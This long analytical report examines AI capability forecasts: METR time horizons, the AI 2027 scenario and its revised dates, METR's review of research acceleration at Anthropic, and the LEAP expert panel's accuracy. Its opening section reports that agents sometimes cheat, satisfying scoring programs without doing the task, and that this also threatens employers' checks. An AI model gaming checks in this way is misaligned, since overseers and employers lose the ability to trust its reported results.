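Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster therefore can't use these tasks to confirm that a model has reached a time horizon of 40 hours, let alone 167.

Cheating makes the problem worse, because an agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In June 2026, METR obtained a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted such runs. The lowest figure puts Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, and the highest exceeds a working month. The scoring rule alone therefore changes the result by 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the fastest measured pace. Cheating also matters to buyers, because an agent that cheats on a test may cheat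 on an employer's checks as well.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may be why models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at choosing what to work on.

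### Benchmark hours and office hours

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such contrived tasks provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He quotes the original paper's list of ways the tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a mistake rarely has serious consequences. The invoice dispute differs from the tasks in all three ways, because the supplier may bargain, the clerk can't send it twenty e-mails, and a wrong payment is hard to recover.

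Much commercial programming resembles METR's tasks, so Witkin goes too far if he means that the chart holds no information about agents at work. But the horizon varies greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, with less reliable data. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held in February 2026, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in programming would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of clicking through websites. This fits the trouble browser agents had with online forms in 2025.

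METR's task times are also longer than an experienced employee would need. Its testers come to each task like a new hire, without knowing the code or the people involved. Someone who has worked on a system for years might finish a task that METR rates at two hours in twenty minutes.

OpenAI has published figures from its own research department, where experts use agents for real work. In September, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the first set, covering January to July 2026, as showing flat progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updated the figures in November, and they no longer fit that reading. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

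In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and that agents at Google do so on tasks of about nine minutes. Forecasters who infer a METR-style horizon from a model's general test scores get figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations predict.

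OpenAI's and Naam's accounts can both be right. If the tasks are placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon that rose from roughly 50 minutes in March to 130 in October. That is a doubling about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is only a rough check, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents became much better at occasionally finishing long tasks while remaining nearly as likely to fail short ones. That improvement would be far more useful to a researcher who reads every result than to a company that wants to use the results without reading them.

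The factor of 33 overstates how much worse agents perform at work, because some of it comes from measuring task length by different people's working times. Naam reports estimates that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the full tenfold difference applied, the messiness of real tasks would account for the remaining factor of about three. Researchers may also give agents harder problems as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate.

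Success depended as much on the type of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

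### What the horizon can predict

A METR contributor considers the long-run slope the most important result and says that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than that. Some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation either, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work.

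A simplified calculation shows why checking time matters. Suppose a task takes a person h minutes, checking an agent's result takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)h, so delegation saves time when c is less than p × h. For an hour-long task at 50% success, ten minutes of checking brings the person's expected time down to 40 minutes, while 40 minutes of checking raises it to 70. An agent that fails half the time therefore saves time for a programmer who can check its work by running a set of tests, but may not for a lawyer who has to reread every source behind a memo.

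METR has begun to measure agents by cost as well as time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and above those budgets humans achieved more for the same money.

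OpenAI's researchers seem to be using agents heavily before the agents are reliable. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, although the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its staff are expert at checking this kind of work. Even so, a forecaster who expected heavy use only after the 80% horizon reached half a day would have been wrong about them. That forecast might be right for a finance department, where checks are slower and an undetected mistake costs more.

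## AI 2027 and its revisions: forecasting by milestones

OpenAI's researchers are using agents to build the next generation of models. If this speeds up research enough, better models will arrive sooner than METR's trend implies, and they will speed up research further. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts on this possibility. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its dates several times since, with the largest change on 10 November 2026.

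The group forecasts milestones inside AI companies. At the Automated Coder milestone, the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, it would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The company could reach either milestone without dismissing anyone or selling the AI.

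### A story set in its authors' likeliest year

*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. These agents bungle many tasks and don't catch on widely, although many companies find some use for them. Coding agents do better, taking instructions over office chat and sometimes saving a programmer days of work. In early 2026, OpenBrain's agents speed up its research on algorithms by 50%. Late that year it sells a version that costs a tenth as much, and junior programmers have trouble finding jobs. By March 2027 OpenBrain has automated its coding, and by the end of the year its AI far exceeds human ability.

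The part about 2025 was right in outline. Browser agents did struggle with ordinary errands, and programming was where agents made a difference.

A scenario needs one date for each event, and the authors chose the year they considered most likely. Their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The most likely year and the median differ because an event can happen decades after the most likely year but only a little before it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives a 75% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year, and the median is late 2029. An employer who read the scenario as a plain prediction for 2027 would have been more confident in the date than its authors were.

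### The trouble with accelerating curves

The scenario came with a quantitative model that extrapolated METR's time horizons. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, attacked this assumption in a long critique. If the next doubling takes d months, then all future doublings together take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = 10d

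With a current doubling time (d) of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite in 45 months. The starting horizon hardly matters, since a model that could handle 15-second tasks would reach infinity on the same day as one that could handle 15-minute tasks if both horizons were currently doubling at the same speed. Titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted past data poorly.

Eli Lifland, who led the work on that model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised it, but he still thought faster-than-exponential growth was likely. People can work on a project of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, but it doesn't show that the change has begun or that 10% is the right figure, so titotal's objection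 to the dates still applies.

### From effective compute to an Automated Coder

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which relies on effective compute. This quantity combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

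To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecaster first uses METR's measurements to relate time horizon to effective compute. The forecaster then decides how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which determines how much effective compute it requires. Finally, the model simulates when developers will reach that amount. In the simulation, algorithms improve faster as agents take over more of the coding. The forecaster enters a range for each uncertain parameter, and many runs with different values produce a distribution of dates.

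The new model gave later dates than the old one, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. By April they had moved their dates earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

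*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR's enlarged task set had shown a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

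On a plain exponential, Kokotajlo's change in doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by about 21 months, and his change in the requirement from three working years to one brings it forward by about six more. Getting from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025 to three working years takes 13.7 doublings, which would last until March 2032 at the slower rate and June 2030 at the faster one. Lowering the requirement to one year then moves the date to December 2029. Kokotajlo's own medians were at least a year and a half earlier than these dates because his model allows for faster-than-exponential growth and for agents that speed up research.

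In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters who disagree about how sharply the curve bends can get vastly different dates. It also added two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, one using coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) and the other using revenue.

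### The uplift rule

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate the excess over 1. If u0 is today's uplift and the excess doubles every d months, then after t months

u(t) = 1 + (u0 - 1) × 2^(t/d)

If the uplift starts at 1.5 and its excess over 1 doubles every five months, the uplift reaches 2 after five months, 3 after ten and 5 after fifteen.

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.25, doublings. That is 21 months and leads to May 2028. Other plausible inputs move the date considerably:

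| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Estimates of present uplift span almost the whole range in the table. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic employees' estimates in an April survey had a geometric mean of 4. METR's figures are probably too low, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up (METR, 2026). Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

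The employees' answers are probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on an earlier staff survey, and objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. Earlier METR research also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Kokotajlo replies that a bias affects the doubling time only if the bias changes over time. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because one of the models compared, Mythos Preview, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

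His reply works if employees exaggerate the excess by a constant factor. But when uplift is close to 1, a small error in uplift causes a proportionally large error in the excess. If the true starting uplift had been 1.1 instead of 1.25, the excess would have risen thirtyfold. METR also found that the models of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. The excess for those developers was therefore negative, and the rule can't be used to extrapolate from a negative number.

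### Revenue as evidence about capability

Revenue measures adoption, since people pay for AI they use or expect to use. The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to estimate when a capability will arrive. It reasons that customers spend more as models become more useful, so a forecaster can extrapolate spending to the level that would accompany an Automated Coder.

As an example with an invented threshold, suppose an Automated Coder arrives when the leading company's annual run rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) reaches $1 trillion, and that this run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. It would then have to grow a little over fifteenfold, which would take until October 2027 at tenfold growth a year or until January 2029 at threefold growth.

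Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out in April that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts this growth can last, since some of it came from catching up with OpenAI. Revenue also depends on prices and sales staff, and a developer can earn more by finding new customers for a model it already has. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but it is a less direct measure of what the forecaster wants to know.

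In August, all three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder, and the authors found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because the methods set the requirement differently but use the same model to simulate how soon developers will meet it.

The group also judged in April that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%. The scenario reaches automated coding 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, automated coding would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 70 to 90%, it would arrive between May and December 2027.

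AI 2027 put the leading company's revenue run rate at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's had reached about $65 billion by the end of July, according to a Reuters report that cited one source. The scenario therefore predicted paid use too late, although it had predicted capabilities too early. It probably underestimated how much customers would pay for coding agents that still needed supervision. Delaying every event in the scenario to match the slower progress in capabilities would have made the revenue forecast worse.

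### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision is based largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Growth in this score has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably mattered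 a good deal in late 2025.

Part of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models.

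In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these polls very little weight. The polls took employees little effort to answer, and an engineer who works faster may just wait longer for an experiment to finish.

The estimate also depends on which models are compared. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure may be lower because tests had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part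 of the measured acceleration is not real. Or rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's own figures are the better guide.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it instead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025, because they were already common by then.

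Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret that evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on a number that has since moved several forecasts by years.

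### How twice as fast became 1.7

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. This follows closely from METR's two estimates, that the pace is 1.9 times the old one and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of it (0.72) to the original 1 gives 1.72. Starting from METR's rounder "twice" gives 1.8. The same arithmetic gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end, so the estimate is less precise than "1.7" suggests.

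Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. This doesn't contradict METR's figure of two, which covers all causes of acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier pace before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling. However, 2.25 is well inside METR's range.

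METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of the company's assessment, judging it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration under way.

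Speeding up overall AI progress 1.7-fold is much harder than speeding up programmers by the same factor, because much of the progress comes from additional computing power, which faster programmers don't supply, and research also has to wait for experiments to run. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold pace of overall progress by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this pace is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Models can be less capable than the scenario projected for a given date and still be speeding up research more than it projected.

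### The November forecast

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, and in August Kokotajlo had given an even chance of one arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

One of several checks on the date extrapolates research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

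| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |
| Research taste at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |

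For the February date, the forecasters kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is a standard way to take account of new evidence, but the remaining runs are a small and unusual fraction. They are informative only if the model's structure is sound and just its parameter values were wrong. If the structure is wrong, those runs may match November's figure by accident and predict 2027 poorly. The forecasters haven't determined which is the case. When they also required a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because growth from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold over those months is less steep than in most of the runs they had first kept.

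Anthropic's measure of automation supports an early date, but it has a short history. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Extending a six-month rise to the end of 2027 assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already leads.

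The methods in the table also share sources. Anthropic's benchmark scores, its employees' opinions and its automation ratings all describe one developer over roughly one year. If that was an unusually good year for Anthropic, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, had expected most of METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier. But in a second post, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, because past measurements are noisy and a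 small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

Lifland and colleagues admit they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but think it very unlikely that such errors would overturn their main conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees that they moved in the right direction. Their disagreement matters little to a government deciding whether to prepare for automated research in 2027, because even a 40% chance would justify preparing. It matters more to a company that would lose money by reorganising for 2027 if the technology came in 2030.

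### Will faster research keep getting faster?

The forecast for the period after the Automated Coder milestone depends on whether AI's contributions to research make further advances come faster. Better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement is usually harder to find.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and can then run twice as many automated researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or nine months. The one after that takes less than seven, and progress accelerates until it reaches a physical limit. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the next takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

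The computing power available for experiments is a further constraint. Twice as many researchers sharing the same computers may complete only 1.4 times as much research. If ideas are also 1.5 times as hard to find, the next doubling takes nearly 13 months instead of nine, so even a modest shortage of computing power can make progress slow down rather than speed up.

METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely for these reasons. It reports that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that finding. A year without such bottlenecks would be enough for the 2027 dates in AI 2027, but it wouldn't show that progress continues to accelerate afterwards.

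Forecasters surveyed before the recent acceleration doubted that AI progress would triple in pace. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform people at open-ended, month-long research projects, the figures were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups evidently thought that AI could do excellent research without tripling the pace of progress. The sample is tiny, and forecasters might well answer differently after seeing METR's findings at Anthropic.

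### What automated research would mean for other companies

The leading AI company could reach either milestone before anything changed in a finance department elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses an AI to automate its coding in March 2027 but doesn't release a cheaper version of that AI until July, and a real developer could wait longer.

A research agent's skills may also not carry over to office work. The tests behind METR's estimate cover well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and METR is less certain about acceleration on broader work. Settling an invoice dispute by e-mail with an evasive supplier is an example of broader work. Still, a company with automated researchers could use them to improve its office agents, so the milestone would probably speed up progress on those agents too.

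Even then, faster research shortens only part of the wait. Suppose a finance department needs a model that is 12 months away at the old pace of AI progress, and then needs another 12 months to connect its records, satisfy its auditors and train its staff. If the pace doubles, the model arrives after six months and the department is ready after 18 months instead of 24. Even a tenfold speedup leaves a wait of more than 13 months, unless the new agents also shorten the integration. They might convert the old records within days, but if an auditor requires a year's track record, the department still has to wait a year.

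The participants in METR's survey disagreed about this second part of the process much more than about research. The experts' median estimates of the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained when participants assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects of faster AI progress on the world.

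The November forecast therefore gives an ordinary employer reason to consider that much better agents could be on sale in 2028, and to avoid commitments that would be costly if they were. It does not include a probability that the employer's staff will be using those agents by then, or that anyone will have stopped checking the agents' work.

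## The LEAP panel: expert forecasts of capability and use

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who share one model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked with METR on the small survey about accelerating AI progress, also collects forecasts from hundreds of people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel forecasts both what models can do and how much people use them, so its record gives some indication of which is easier to predict.

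### How the panel works

At launch, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute began the surveys in June 2025 and plans to run one roughly every month for at least three years.

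Each survey has five or six questions, with background information and past values where available. Panellists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured by rules like the Brier score, so it needs a resolution criterion for every question before anyone answers.

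For a yes-or-no event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For example, the experts' median answers for the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. A panellist who gives those answers sees a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile should contain the outcome only half the time, so an outcome somewhat outside it is only weak evidence that the forecast was poor.

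The headline figure of 18% hides a good deal of disagreement. A quarter of the experts put their own median at 9% or lower, and another quarter put it at 30% or higher. Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pool the distributions. The variance of the pool then splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

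For work hours in 2030, the pool had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty. Even if the experts had all agreed on a central forecast, that uncertainty would have left a standard deviation of 16 points.

People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and it has long been concerned with risks from AI. Staff of the leading AI developers made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much people used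 AI themselves.

### Capability forecasts and what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the panel's fourth survey, conducted in November and December 2025. Panellists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

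That score is for the test's problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the problem set. Eight out of 15 is 53%, so his figure may come from a better result on the same problems, or it may come from a different set.

The set has 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The panel clearly underestimated progress, but its forecast was only a few problems below the result.

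There is more evidence that the experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test made up of problems like those that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score was 19% at the time of the first survey, in the summer of 2025. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Todd puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, so models passed the level expected for 2030 more than four years early. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%.

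The experts also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030, and a 60% chance that it would by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved one. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. If the solution holds up in time, the 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. In a separate survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

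In the eighth survey, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times out of five) at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

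### Forecasts of use and what happened

The panel expected people to use generative AI in 4% of work hours at the end of 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd reports that the 2025 share was 5.7%, so the forecast was 30% too low.

However, the panel expected faster growth than occurred. The institute had shown panellists a starting value of 2%, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panellists therefore forecast a doubling, but if 4.1% is right, the share rose by about 40%. A forecaster who knew the later figure and predicted no change would have been slightly more accurate than the panel. The measured 5.7% also lies within the range of estimates for a year earlier, so the panel's error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data.

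If the odds that an hour of work involves AI keep growing at the rate implied by those two figures, the share will reach roughly 10% by the end of 2027 and about 25% by the end of 2030. Both are above the panel's medians, but the 2030 figure is below the median expert's 75th-percentile forecast of 28%.

Revenue grew much faster. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the total at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

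The superforecasters expected more growth than the companies themselves did, and their forecast was still too low. Epoch AI cites investor reporting that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic was projecting four times or less. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, which leaves about $21 billion of the combined total for OpenAI. Growth at the planned rates would have brought that total to about $82 billion at most.

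Their error could grow a good deal by December. You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate most recently took about four months to double, though they warn that the dates and amounts are uncertain. One more doubling by the end of the year would bring it to $210 billion and make the forecast 57% too low. The total also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

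### Did the panel do better on use?

The table compares each forecast with the latest outcome. The revenue forecast comes from superforecasters. The others come from the median expert, except the 4% for work hours, which Todd attributes to "most" forecasters.

| Quantity and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome so far | Error relative to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey | 58% too low |
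| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94%, September 2026 | 20% too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 10% above, with over seven months left |
| Work hours with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | 30% too low |
| OpenAI and Anthropic run rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion, August 2026 | 14% too low |

If Todd's 53% is the right figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, that forecast was 74% too low.

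So far the panel has been somewhat more accurate on use than on capability, and relative errors understate the difference. A score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 75% can never be more than 25% too low, but odds have no upper limit. The experts' forecast for FrontierMath corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and the result to nearly 16 to 1, so they were off by a factor of five. On work hours, they were off by a factor of about 1.5.

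But two questions about use and three about capability are too few to support a general rule. Only the work-hours forecast has reached its date, and panellists made it at most about half a year ahead, so the share had little time to change. The FrontierMath forecast was for a date more than five years away. If revenue doubles once more by December, the error on revenue will be about as large as the one on LiveCodeBench Pro.

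Another group of forecasters showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media, who predicted values for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were within 3% on a test of machine-learning research, 9% too high on a test of software repairs, 17% too low on simple computer use and 24% too low on cybersecurity. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, which was 47% below the actual $30.4 billion.

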